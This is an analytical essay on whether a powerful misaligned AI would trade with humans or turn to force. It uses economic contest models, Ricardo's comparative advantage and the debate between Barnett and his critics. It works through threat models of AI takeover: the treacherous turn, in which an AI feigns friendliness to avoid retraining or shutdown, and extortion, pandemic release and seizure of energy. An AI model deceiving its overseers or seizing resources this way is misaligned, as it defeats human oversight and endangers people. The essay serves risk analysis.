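# Is there a level of ability above which force would pay an AI better than trade?

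## The dispute over whether a powerful AI would take or trade

An AI agent is a computer program that chooses its own actions over many steps to reach a goal, such as planning a conference or running a software project. Several companies are trying to build agents that would do nearly every kind of work better than people. Writers on AI risk disagree about what such an agent would do if its goals differed from those of the people around it. Some expect it to take what it needs for its goals by force once it can. Others expect it to earn and bargain for those things, roughly as a company does, even after it could win a fight.

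### Why an AI would want resources

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those of the people it deals with. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* uses the word in nearly the same sense, for a gap between an AI's goals and its makers' goals. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with broadly human abilities.) The word does not imply malice. The usual example is an AI that wants there to be as many paperclips as possible and has no feelings about people.

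Such an AI would still want a great deal. Making paperclips takes wire, machines, electricity and floor space, all of which money can buy. The AI also has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then make no more paperclips. An AI that wanted to produce mathematical proofs would likewise need computers and electricity, and would have the same reason to stay switched on. Almost any goal that can be better achieved with more resources gives an agent a reason to acquire them. An exception would be an AI with a goal that took few resources and could be completed.

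*The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, which was being discussed online by April 2024, bases a prediction on this. It argues that somebody will build a powerful misaligned AI, because aligning an AI with its designers' goals looks technically hard and many actors might build powerful systems. On this argument, the AI will try to disempower humanity because doing so would help with a large range of misaligned goals. If it is capable of this and tries by 2100, it will succeed.

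The argument that a powerful AI would take rather than trade has a weak step, which is the inference from wanting resources to disempowering the people who hold them. Most people want more money than they have, and most of them work for it rather than take it by force.

### The two pictures

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has challenged that link in the argument for several years. He compared two pictures of the future in a 25 April 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a page of short posts he began in March 2020 (Barnett, 2020).

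He calls the first one the treacherous turn. In it, a very smart misaligned AI pretends to be friendly while it is weak, because people would retrain or shut down an AI that admitted to other aims. When it is strong enough, it takes over the world by surprise and pursues its goal with nothing to hold it back, which goes very badly for humans. The takeover requires a lead large enough for one agent or coalition to take control of the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* traces the phrase to him, and writers now apply it to states armed with AI as well as to AI systems.

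In the scenario Barnett finds more likely, no single AI becomes strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise, partly because other AIs are about as strong. Misaligned AIs instead campaign for legal rights, get jobs, trade their labour for property, and live under law indefinitely. That law would descend from today's law, so humans would keep their property and many of their rights even after becoming a minor force in the world. Barnett compares these AIs to genetically engineered people, who might well become cleverer than everyone else but whom he would still expect to work within existing institutions.

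In the post *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) expects humans to lose much of their share of wealth and authority. He counts that loss as peaceful only if it leaves people secure. A world in which AIs stole all of humanity's wealth would fail that test, and so would one in which they heated the atmosphere until nobody could live in it.

The best-known recent defence of the treacherous turn is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Linch (2026) restated the case for catastrophe in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, starting from the claim that companies are building systems that will outdo people at almost every task of economic or military importance, and whose goals their makers can try to shape but cannot be sure of. On Barnett's side, *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues from evolutionary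 biology and game theory that a misaligned AI would mostly cooperate with people or keep out of their way, and the economist Garett Jones has pointed out that very powerful parties already live beside very weak ones and mostly trade with them. *AGI & War* replies to Jones that destroying people now destroys most of what there is to gain, because human labour is at present the most valuable input to production, but that this may not stay true once machines do the work.

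### Trade, extortion and seizure

"Compromise" covers a lot in this debate, so this section uses narrower terms. Trade is an exchange that both sides prefer to having no dealings at all, and that either could refuse and still keep what he already had, as when a baker sells a customer a loaf. Extortion is a transfer agreed under threat, which the payer prefers only to the threat being carried out. If a man threatens to break the baker's window unless he gets fifty pounds a week, the baker pays because a new window would cost more, but he would have been better off had the man never come in. Seizure is taking by force or stealth without any agreement, as when a burglar empties the till. Coercion, here, means extortion and seizure together.

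Extortion is hard to classify as taking or trading, because it looks like a deal and both sides prefer it to a fight. An AI could support itself through extortion without ever using violence.

### Being able to win is not enough

Barnett's main argument grants his opponents a good deal. Suppose that an AI could take over the world. Whether it would do so still depends on what takeover yields compared with what the same AI could get lawfully. Let V be what the AI would hold after a successful takeover, p its chance of success, C the cost of the attempt, and W the wealth it could build up within the law. If a failed attempt leaves it with nothing, takeover pays only when

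$$pV - C > W.$$

Greater ability to win raises p but changes nothing else on the left-hand side. War uses up things the winner would have wanted to own. It can also fail, and a plot is more likely to leak before it starts if it needs more allies. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (6 December 2024), Barnett argues that a legal way to pursue their goals would give misaligned AIs a reason to stay within the rules. In the comments, he considers a paperclip-making AI of roughly human ability. Theft or fraud would risk imprisonment or deactivation, either of which would stop it from making paperclips. If it can own property, it does better to earn money and buy them.

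That case is about an AI of roughly human ability. For a much stronger AI, p rises and C falls, which ought to favour takeover. Barnett argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that the motive for takeover shrinks as well. Hunter-gatherers have no power over the policies of modern states, so hardly anyone today has a reason to fight them. By the same reasoning, as humans lose influence they become easier to eliminate, but there is also less reason to eliminate them.

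This removes one motive for force, clearing away an obstacle, but does much less to remove another, taking something valuable from a weak group. Barnett himself raises a version of this second motive when he notes that people clear forests without bearing the animals any grudge. He thinks humans would fare better than wild animals because they can negotiate and keep agreements, and because they might upgrade their own minds to keep up. These reasons show that an AI could trade with people, but not that it would gain more by trading than by taking what they have. Weak humans are also not entirely harmless as long as they can build another AI with rival goals.

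Critics also question whether the losses from a war would deter a powerful AI. For an AI that could go on to build power stations around the sun, the damage from a war on Earth might be negligible, and fifty years of rebuilding a tolerable delay. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the AI would gain 40 by lawful means and 100 from a successful takeover, and would lose 20 in the war whether or not it won. It would then need a better than 60 per cent chance of winning to prefer force. If the prize were 10,000 instead, it would need only a chance above 0.6 per cent. But if it could get 9,000 of that 10,000 lawfully, it would need a chance above 90 per cent, and if it could get 9,990, it would do better by lawful means even if victory were certain. A huge prize therefore favours force only when the AI could get just a small part of it lawfully, and the two camps seldom argue about that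 share directly.

The other early reply is that a property right is worth something only while someone with hard power (soldiers, weapons and police) is willing to uphold it, and those with hard power have often taken property for themselves. Landlords in countries that went through communist revolutions had valid titles and lost their land anyway. AIs could lose their property too. If they came to own most of the world's capital within a few years while humans still ran the governments, those governments would be tempted to tax it away. One commenter under *Consider granting AIs freedom* makes the related point that an AI with legal rights would have to worry about losing them later. An AI that expects to lose its lawful wealth should count W as small, which makes an early strike more attractive.

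W is smaller still for an AI that the law treats as property and that can own nothing. Barnett therefore proposes letting AIs own themselves and make contracts, drawing on work by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. His forecast of peaceful trade depends partly on humans adopting this policy, which he admits would be very unpopular at first.

Steven Byrnes, Barnett's most persistent critic in that discussion, doubts that the policy would do what Barnett wants. A paperclip maker that cannot own property can still bring about a fair number of paperclips. It can bring about many more with property, and more again if it also secretly releases a pandemic from which it stands to gain. He argues that wherever the law draws its line, some AI will see something to gain by crossing it and look for a way to do so without being caught. Barnett replies that well-designed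 rules can leave the great majority of possible agents with no strong reason to harm people. He sets aside an AI that values theft for its own sake, to which the argument does not apply. They disagree about how often a very able agent would find a crime worth committing after allowing for the risk of discovery, an empirical question on which neither has a measurement.

### When the settlement is itself extortion

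Barnett also relies on a standard argument from the study of war, that rational enemies can usually find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. Goldstein's paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which grew partly out of an online exchange between Barnett and the writer Wei Dai, argues that the usual reasons such settlements fail are especially likely to apply between humans and AIs. Byrnes objects that even a successful settlement may amount to extortion. Suppose an AI could double its wealth, on average, by releasing a pandemic. People could pay the AI as much as it would expect to gain, and both sides would prefer this to the pandemic. But the AI, or another like it, could soon come back and demand more.

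He reasons that as AIs grow stronger, they lose less by going to war and living humans have less to offer them, so the terms get worse for humans. The last "negotiated solution" is that people are allowed to die painlessly if they do not resist.

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett accepts that extortion of this kind could happen. He doubts that it would leave people worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would add so much to total wealth that humans could pay and still have a comfortable retirement. He says he has not fully defended this claim. It also changes the standard of comparison, since people could be richer than they would have been without AIs and still be victims of extortion. Barnett considers worse outcomes possible too, and has put the chance of a misaligned AI directly causing human extinction at around 5 per cent, assuming that AI transforms the world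 this century.

### Before and after

If the terms worsen as Byrnes describes, there is some level of strength past which even extortion is more trouble for an AI than seizure. Other critics have described such a point more directly, as the stage at which an AI would lose nothing significant by moving against people and gain nothing by trading with them. One of them estimated that any faction, not only an AI, could conquer everyone else if it had perhaps ten to a hundred times the resources of the rest of the planet, but he did not explain how he arrived at the figure.

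Yudkowsky and Soares argue that below a certain level of ability, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist having its goals changed. Above that level, an attempt would succeed, so whatever keeps the AI safe has to work the first time. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) ask why anyone should expect such a "sharp distinction". They see a long continuum between agents with no power and agents that could easily take over the world. Microsoft, for example, is somewhere in the middle, because nobody could easily switch the company off but it could not conquer anything. In their view, AIs would pass through the same middle region, where people could watch for trouble and correct it.

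It is reasonable to expect an AI's ability to grow gradually, and this counts against the idea that all the danger arrives overnight. But gradual growth doesn't settle what an agent would choose as it becomes more able, and its choice could still change suddenly. A tenant whose salary rises a little every year switches from renting to buying in a single month, even though his pay has barely changed from the months before.

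## What a sharp threshold would be

People who expect a sharp threshold between trade and force may be making any of four claims. One is that there is a switching point, a level of relative strength at which an agent begins to gain more from coercion than from trade. For a tenant, the switching point is the salary at which buying becomes a better deal than renting. Another claim is that there is a discontinuity in returns, meaning that the gains from coercion jump, or rise very steeply, with a small increase in ability. A burglar whose ladder is a foot too short to reach the window gets nothing, but with one more foot he can take whatever is in the house.

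The other two claims are about what an onlooker would see. The agent's behaviour might change abruptly, from honest dealing one week to robbery the next. Or its ability might grow so fast that it passed the switching point before anyone noticed.

Any of these can be true without all the others. The tenant reaches a switching point and changes his behaviour abruptly, but his returns never jump, because a slightly higher salary makes buying only slightly more attractive. A child prodigy may improve very quickly at chess without reaching a point at which robbery pays.

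### Abrupt behaviour from smooth payoffs

Suppose that the world's total wealth is 100, of which an AI lawfully holds 30 and people hold 70. A war between them would destroy 30. The winner would take the remaining 70, and the loser would have nothing. If p is the AI's chance of winning, war gives it 70p on average and peace gives it 30. War therefore pays when

$$p > \frac{30}{70} = \frac{3}{7},$$

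or about 43 per cent.

An AI's behaviour can have a sharp threshold even when its payoffs change smoothly, as they do in this example. War is worth 29.4 to the AI at a 42 per cent chance of winning and 30.8 at 44 per cent, and an AI that picks the better option switches from peace to war somewhere between the two.

The AI gains almost nothing by going to war at the switching point, but people lose 30 on average, which is the amount the war destroys. They have 70 just below that point, and just above it they have a four in seven chance of keeping 70, which is worth 40 on average.

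Behaviour changes this abruptly only if the choice is all or nothing. An AI that could also steal small amounts might take slightly more each month as it got better at hiding the theft, with no clear point at which it stopped being honest. Many AIs with different holdings would also switch from trade to force at different times.

The switching point moves when the terms of peace or war change. If the AI lawfully comes to hold 60 and war would destroy 30, it needs a chance of winning above 6/7, or 86 per cent, to do better by fighting. If war would destroy only 1, leaving the winner with 99, it needs a chance above 60/99, or 61 per cent. If war would destroy 30 and the AI already holds 70 or more, there is no switching point, because it does no better by fighting even when it is sure to win.

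### How strength becomes a chance of winning

The example gives the switching point as a chance of winning, but an AI's developers would want to know how strong the AI has to be. Economists connect the two with a contest function, a formula that gives each side's chance of winning from the two sides' strengths. The most common one comes from Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying. If r is the AI's strength divided by people's strength, then

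$$p = \frac{r^m}{1 + r^m}.$$

The number m is the decisiveness of the contest, or how much a given edge in strength raises the chance of winning. Two equal sides have even chances whatever m is. A side three times as strong as its opponent wins 75 per cent of the time when m is 1, and almost 99 per cent of the time when m is 4. To raise its chance of winning from 20 to 80 per cent when m is 1, a side must go from a quarter of its opponent's strength to four times it, a sixteenfold increase. When m is 4, it only has to double its relative strength, from about 0.7 to 1.4 times its opponent's.

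Decisiveness can naturally be read as the absence of luck. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in their survey *Economics of Conflict*, describe a derivation in which each side's performance is its strength multiplied by a random factor. The less that factor varies, the higher m is. They knew of no empirical estimates of the functions that relate strength to the chance of winning, although economists routinely estimate the corresponding formulas for production. So no one can look up m for a war between states, let alone for a conflict between people and AIs.

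Putting the example and the formula together gives the relative strength at which war would begin to pay.

| AI's lawful holding | Lost in war | Chance of winning needed | Relative strength needed if m = 1 | Relative strength needed if m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 43% | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 60 | 30 | 86% | 6.0 | 1.57 |
| 30 | 1 | 30% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 60 | 1 | 61% | 1.54 | 1.11 |

When the decisiveness m is low, doubling the AI's lawful holding from 30 to 60 does a great deal to keep the peace. If war destroys 30, the doubling raises the switching point, the strength at which the AI would start to fight, from three quarters of people's strength to six times their strength. With m at 4, the same doubling raises it only from 0.93 to 1.57 times their strength, and an AI that was growing stronger would cover that distance much sooner. Generous terms therefore delay a war less when the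 contest is highly decisive, because all the switching points are then close to equal strength.

An advantage for the defender raises the strength an AI needs before it gains more from force than from trade. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give a version of the formula in which one side can be favoured even when both are equally armed. Suppose that an attacker of equal strength wins only 20 per cent of the time. The AI that holds 30 and would lose 30 in the war must be three times as strong as people if m is 1, but only about 1.3 times as strong if m is 4.

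### More than one switching point

So far the AI's lawful holding has stayed fixed while its strength grew, but an AI that becomes better at fighting will probably become better at earning too. Suppose instead that its lawful share of wealth matches its share of total strength, so that an AI as strong as people holds 50 and one three times as strong holds 75. If m is 1, its chance of winning equals its lawful share, and war never pays as long as it destroys anything. The same is true if m is 4 and war destroys 30.

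If war destroys only 20, an AI up to about 1.2 times as strong as people does better by trading. Between about 1.2 and 3.9 times their strength, it does better by fighting, because it would usually win and does not yet own most of the world. Beyond 3.9 times, it does better by trading again, because it lawfully holds nearly 80 and victory would leave it with no more than 80.

This is a simple version of Barnett's claim that the motive for takeover can shrink as takeover gets easier. The claim holds only if the law keeps giving the AI a share in line with its strength, and if the AI would still lose a lot by fighting a war it was certain to win. If a very strong AI lost only 1 by fighting, it would gain more from war than from peace until it was nearly a hundred times as strong as people. Even where the claim holds, the AI has to pass through the dangerous middle range of strength to reach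 the safe one.

### Where a jump could come from

Military theory offers one reason to expect steep returns. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for a battle in which every soldier can aim at any enemy. Each army then loses men at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still shooting. A larger army benefits twice, because it fires more shots and each of its men receives fewer. Lanchester's square law therefore says that an army's fighting strength is the quality of its soldiers multiplied by the square of their number. If 1,000 men fight 800 equally good ones to the finish, the larger army wins with 600 men left, since 1,000² − 800² = 600².

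Under this law, having twice as many soldiers is worth as much as having soldiers four times as good. That could matter for AI systems, since anyone with enough computers can run many copies of one program. A larger force also loses fewer men when it wins. The 1,000 men lose 400 of their own, but 2,000 men facing the same 800 lose only 167. So as an agent's numbers grow, it becomes more likely to win and loses less in winning.

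In Lanchester's equations, the stronger army always wins, however small its lead. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that this is Tullock's formula with m taken to infinity, where a side's chance of winning stays at zero until the two sides are equal and then jumps to one. This would be a true discontinuity in returns. But Hirshleifer also cites T. N. Dupuy's study of real battles between the Allies and Germany in the Second World War, whose curves generally steepen near the point of equal forces and then flatten, without a vertical step.

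Hirshleifer thought Tullock's formula wrong for many conflicts, because under it a side that puts up no fight loses everything to an opponent with a single gun. In practice the loser often keeps something. It may have places to hide, and the winner may be tired, distracted or badly informed about where the valuables are. He proposed a formula that depends on the difference between the two sides' strengths:

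$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x-y)}}.$$

Here x is one side's strength, y is the other's, and k is the decisiveness parameter. With k at 0.04, a value Hirshleifer uses, a side that puts nothing into fighting an opponent of strength 100 still has about a 2 per cent chance of winning, or gets about a 2 per cent share.

The two formulas give different results as both sides grow. Under Tullock's, an army of 11 against 10 has the same chance of winning as one of 1,100 against 1,000. Under Hirshleifer's, the army of 1,100 has a much better chance, because its lead is 100 rather than 1. With k at 0.04, moving from a 20 to an 80 per cent chance always takes about 69 extra units of strength. That is roughly a doubling, from 65 to 135, against an opponent of strength 100, but an increase of only about 7 per cent against an opponent of strength 1,000. So if conflict between AIs and people followed Hirshleifer's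 formula, the same percentage lead would become more decisive as the forces on both sides got larger.

Hirshleifer's formula also produces an abrupt change in behaviour, even though the payoffs are smooth. In his model, each side chooses how much to spend on the fight in response to the other's spending. As its rival spends more, a side at first spends more to stay ahead. At some point it does better to surrender and keep the little that leaves it, so its best choice drops at once to zero. With a prize of 200 and the same k, a side does best to spend 169 if its rival spends 125, but nothing if its rival spends 126.

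In this case the weaker side is the one that changes its behaviour. Hirshleifer works through a contest in which one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The side that values it more spends about 66 and takes 93 per cent of the prize, while the other side does not resist. A sharp threshold between people and AIs might look like this. An AI would grow steadily more threatening until people suddenly stopped resisting, and no war would show when the threshold was crossed.

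### Dealings without an enforcer

In the 100-unit example, the AI's 30 and people's 70 are safe until somebody starts a war. Economists have also studied cases where each side must guard its own property because nobody else will. Those cases are the better comparison for an AI too strong for any court or police force to restrain.

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. His examples include gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners facing claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and dealings between states. He argues that such anarchy is a form of order and can last. Each party divides its efforts between using what it has and fighting over what others have, and that division can become stable.

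Anarchy lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, which requires decisiveness to be low enough. Each party's income must also stay above the minimum it needs to survive. Otherwise anarchy may give way to hierarchy, in which one party rules, or to what Hirshleifer calls amorphy, in which nobody holds territory and everybody consumes what they find, as fish do in the open sea.

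Garfinkel and Skaperdas present a simple model that helps explain why decisiveness matters so much. Two equal parties each divide their resources between weapons and useful goods. The goods go into a common pool, and a contest decides who gets them. Each party then puts a fraction m/(m+1) of its resources into weapons, where m measures how decisive the contest is. That fraction is half when m is 1 and four fifths when m is 4, so each party's average income falls from a half to a fifth of what it started with. A party that needed a quarter to survive could live on the first income but not the second. High decisiveness can therefore violate both of Hirshleifer's conditions at once.

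In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), Hirshleifer observes that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones. They have less to lose by neglecting production, so they put a larger share of their resources into fighting. He uses this to explain why political systems redistribute income from the rich to the poor. The richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough.

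Suppose, in the survey's model, that an AI has nine tenths of all resources, people have the other tenth, and both are equally good at making weapons and goods. People would put everything they had into weapons. With m at 1, the AI would put about a quarter of its resources into weapons, and people would end up with 32 per cent of the goods, more than three times their share of the resources. With m at 4, they would get only about 7 per cent.

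A party that is very good at useful work has another reason to arm less, because it gives up more output for each weapon it makes. If one party is four times as productive as the other and m is 1, the less productive party makes twice as many weapons and wins two times out of three, provided that neither runs out of resources. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, finds more generally that a party's power falls as the market value of its resources rises, other things being equal. That would help people facing an AI that was excellent at manufacturing but ordinary at fighting. It might not help them against an AI that was far better than people at both, since that AI would not have to give up as much output for each weapon.

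Skaperdas also shows that two parties who have no property rights and deal only once need not end up in conflict. In a simple example from Hirshleifer's 1989 paper, two rivals face a prize of 100 under his difference formula, with k at 0.04. If neither is armed, the first unit of weapons costs 1 and raises a side's chance of winning by one percentage point, which is also worth 1. Neither side gains by arming, so they stay at peace and each keeps 50. Under Tullock's formula this peace would collapse, because a side with even the smallest weapon would win the whole prize from an unarmed opponent.

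But one party can dominate the other even when they cooperate in Skaperdas's sense. If the stronger party gets a larger share because of the force it could use, that share is closer to extortion than to trade. The absence of fighting therefore does not show that an agent is still below its switching point, because it may already be getting better terms through coercion.

### What else an AI would weigh

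All these models assume that the parties care only about how much they end up with. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a fuller list of what would affect an AI's decision in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). He begins with conditions that must hold before the question of incentives arises. The AI must be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them, and its plans must include takeover as an option. It must also care about what happens in the world over a long enough period. An AI whose only aim is to fetch coffee within five minutes would gain nothing from a takeover that takes longer.

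For an AI that meets these conditions, Carlsmith names five factors. One is the chance of success. The others are how satisfied the AI would be with its best peaceful option, how much it would value the world it would hold after winning, how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, and how much it dislikes trying and failing. Write W for the peaceful option and V for the world after victory, as before, I for the dislike of the means, and F for how far failure would leave it below zero. For an AI that goes by averages, takeover then pays when

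$$p(V - I) - (1-p)F > W, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{W + F}{V - I + F}.$$

In the 100-unit example, W is 30, V is 70, and I and F are zero, so the required chance of success is again 3/7. If failure would leave the AI 10 units worse off than having nothing, the required chance rises to 1/2. A dislike of lying and killing worth 10 units also raises it to 1/2.

Fear of failure deters an AI less as failure becomes less likely. An AI with no other deterrent would attack once it was certain to win, however terrible the penalty for losing. A dislike of violence could still deter an AI that was certain to win. If the AI in the example disliked violence as much as a loss of 40 or more, it would never attack. An AI trained to find violence repugnant might therefore have no switching point, even if it were strong enough to win any war.

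Carlsmith returned to the framework in February 2025 with the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with $10 million. But she would have to flee abroad and live under a false name, so she may value the money much less than she would at home. Her choice also depends on how much she likes her job, how much she minds stealing and how much she fears prison. An AI that could take over a country only by destroying it should likewise judge the prize by the value of the ruins, not of the flourishing country it would have liked to own.

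Carlsmith's main conclusion is that the usual argument for AI takeover depends heavily on the premise that the AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI would not need to worry about failure, and it could look for a route that avoided whatever it disliked. If it had a rule against killing people, it might find a method that it did not consider killing, or build another AI to do the killing. Even a slight preference for ruling the world would then be enough to motivate a takeover. Once the chance of success is well below 100 per cent, or only a few routes are open, all the other factors matter again. Carlsmith thinks it worryingly plausible that a superintelligent AI could become able to take over this easily, especially if progress is fast, but also that people may well be able to prevent it.

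Barnett repeated, in a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, that an AI able to take over easily might still do better not to. Another reader replied that Carlsmith's word "easily" already covers the losses from war and the risk of defeat. That is right, but the reply leaves out what the AI could get peacefully. Even so, if victory were certain and without losses, an AI that cared only about wealth would prefer takeover unless it already owned everything. Barnett's objection therefore holds only if takeover has some drawback, whether damage, resistance or the AI's own scruples.

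Another commenter doubted that such AIs would value peace at all, because he expected their values to have nothing in common with ours. If W is close to zero, an AI with no fear of failure would attack even when its chance of success was close to zero. But Barnett's paperclip maker shares nobody's values and still gains from peace. The objection is stronger for AIs whose goals people would not let them pursue at any price.

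### Passing the point unnoticed

How quickly an AI passes through the dangerous range, and so how much warning people get, depends on decisiveness as well as on the speed of AI progress. If an AI's strength relative to people doubled every year, its chance of winning would take four years to rise from 20 to 80 per cent when m is 1, and one year when m is 4.

Watching the AI's conduct may not help much. A misaligned AI just short of its switching point trades because trade gets it more than force would, and from outside it looks the same as an AI that would always trade.

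Measuring an AI's ability is not enough either, because the switching point can move while that ability stays the same. Suppose an AI lawfully holds 60 of the world's 100 and has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 30. It would need an 86 per cent chance to gain from war on average, so it keeps the peace. Then someone invents a weapon that disables an enemy without damaging anything else, and both sides get it. War would now destroy only 1, and the required chance falls to 61 per cent. The AI's 70 per cent chance is now enough to put it past the switching point, although its strength relative to people hasn't changed.

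## What a strong party gains by trading with a much weaker one

An AI that turned to force would give up whatever it had been earning from trade with people. The economist David Ricardo showed in the early nineteenth century that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. This isn't obvious, since a company does not usually hire somebody who is worse than its existing staff at every task.

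Suppose an AI wants mathematical proofs and also has to repair its computers. In an hour it can produce 100 proofs or do 10 repairs, while a human mechanic can produce a tenth of a proof or do one repair. The AI is a thousand times better at proofs and ten times better at repairs.

Each repair takes the AI six minutes, in which it could have produced 10 proofs. Those 10 proofs are the repair's opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative the AI gives up. The mechanic gives up only a tenth of a proof. He therefore has a comparative advantage in repairs, because his opportunity cost is lower even though he is slower. Both sides gain at any price between 0.1 and 10 proofs per repair. At a price of 2 proofs, the AI saves 8 proofs, and the mechanic gets twenty times as many as he could have produced in the hour.

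This remains true no matter how able the AI becomes, as long as it improves equally at both tasks. If it were a million times better at each, it could still produce 10 proofs in the time one repair takes, and it would still save 8 of them by hiring the mechanic.

### What the mechanic's energy is worth

The mechanic has to eat and keep warm, and the energy this takes could run the AI's computers instead. Suppose the energy he uses in an hour could run the AI for three minutes, long enough to produce 5 proofs. His repair saves the AI 10 proofs, so his work is worth more to the AI than the energy he uses.

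If the AI becomes k times better at both tasks, the repair still saves it 10 proofs, but the energy is worth 5k proofs. Once k is above 2, the AI gains more by taking the energy than by buying the repair, before subtracting what it uses or loses in taking it. The energy's value rises smoothly, from 9.5 proofs when k is 1.9 to 10.5 when k is 2.1, so the AI can reach a switching point without any jump in its returns.

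The AI also has to pay the mechanic, which brings the switching point closer. The higher the price he negotiates, the less the AI loses by robbing him. At a price of 2 proofs, the AI keeps 8 of the 10 that the repair saves, and the energy is worth more than that once k passes 1.6. At a price of 5, taking the energy would be as good as trading from the start.

Losses from seizing the energy raise the switching point. If the AI loses 40 proofs for each hour's worth of energy it seizes, and we ignore the mechanic's pay, force beats trade only when k is above 10. Losing its own time deters the AI for longer, because its time becomes more valuable as it improves. If the seizure takes a minute and a half, force beats trade when k is above 4. If it takes three minutes or more, force never does, because the AI could have produced at least as many proofs in that time as the energy would give it. However,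 an AI that was also getting better at seizing things would need less time.

It matters, too, which of the AI's abilities improves.

| What the AI gets k times better at | Proofs saved by one repair | Proofs the energy would yield | When taking beats trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks | 10 | 5k | k above 2 |
| Repairs only | 10/k | 5 | k above 2 |
| Proofs only | 10k | 5k | never |

In each row, the AI gains more by taking the mechanic's energy than by trading exactly when it could do the repair with less energy than he uses. At the start, the energy he uses for one repair would let the AI do only half of one. The AI's skill at proofs doesn't affect this comparison, because it raises the value of the energy and of the repair in the same proportion. Comparative advantage means only that the mechanic gives up fewer proofs than the AI does by spending time on a repair, so he may still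 use more energy on it than the AI would.

### What the AI is short of

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, base much of their case for peaceful trade on opportunity cost. Their first example is Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would need an hour and charge $300. Alice should hire Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. In the same way, an AI that wanted above all to discover prime numbers might offer people something, such as the formula for a vaccine, in exchange for looking after its computers.

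Alice is short of time, but an AI can run many copies of itself, so Salib and Goldstein expect it to be short of chips or energy. They accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to "seize global power production for itself and let humans starve in the dark." An AI short of chips might prefer to hire people, who don't need them. In the proofs example, such an AI would have no use for the mechanic's energy, since it would have no spare chips to run on it, but his repair would still save it 10 proofs, however able it became.

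In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib goes further and describes an AI that, the more capable it became, the longer it would want to trade with people. This AI is so good at finding primes that it never wants to use a chip for anything else. That is possible for an AI that improves mainly at what it values, as in the last row of the table. An AI that improved just as much at maintenance would have no growing need for human mechanics.

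The economist Noah Smith sets a similar condition in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published on Noahpinion. He says that people might keep good jobs if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people, such as a shortage of computing power or restrictions on the energy or land that data centres may use.

The first limit might not last, because an AI that was good at engineering could help build more chips. It would then run short of energy, land or materials, which people also need. A legal limit on energy might last longer, but only if the AI obeyed it. With k at 10, the AI could gain at most 10 proofs from an hour of the mechanic's work if it kept to the limit, but could get 50 from his energy if it broke the limit. So the limit can make human work worth buying, but the value of that work gives the AI too little reason to obey the limit.

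Salib and Goldstein also compare a single attack with a long series of small exchanges. In their model, a successful attack on a peaceful opponent is worth 5,000 and each exchange is worth 3, so trade has earned more after 1,667 exchanges. They leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally only increase the number of exchanges needed. But if the AI valued each exchange 1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 300. The series can be worth more than 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per exchange.

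The discount might well be that small if exchanges took place every few minutes. But the model also assumes that an attack yields a one-time gain, whereas a captured power station would go on producing electricity for years. If the AI could use that electricity to find primes, the gains from seizure would keep growing too.

### Wages and horses

Both sides can gain from a trade even if one of them earns too little to live on. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Salib for AXRP, pointed out that comparative advantage can hold even when wages are below subsistence. Salib agreed, and said that if far more people could do the work than AIs needed, wages would fall almost to nothing and everybody would die.

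In the proofs example, many mechanics competing for a few repairs would push the price down towards 0.1 proof. But a mechanic who had to buy his energy would have to pay at least what it was worth to the AI, which is 5 proofs for an hour's supply. He could live on his wages only if the price of a repair were between 5 and 10 proofs. As k rises from 1 to 2, the lowest price he can live on rises from 5 to 10 proofs. When k is above 2, he can't live on any price the AI would willingly pay, even if nobody steals anything.

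Something like this happened to horses, whose numbers have fallen since 1890 by about 40 per cent worldwide and about 90 per cent in Europe. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, argues that Ricardo's law never promised that horses would escape slaughter once cars arrived. The law assumes that everyone's labour goes on existing, but a horse's work has to be worth the cost of its feed. *The Economics of Superabundant AI* (2025), by the economist Luis Garicano, opens with the question "When Do Humans Become Horses?" and describes a model in which abundant AI displaces routine workers and people move to tasks at the frontier of knowledge.

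*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* objects that the theory never applied to horses. In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal can each make their own cloth and wine, and each trades only if trade leaves it better off. Horses had no such choice because people owned them. This objection to how Ricardo's theory is used is fair, but it offers little reassurance to a worker who owns only his labour, since an employer will still compare what he produces with what he costs to keep.

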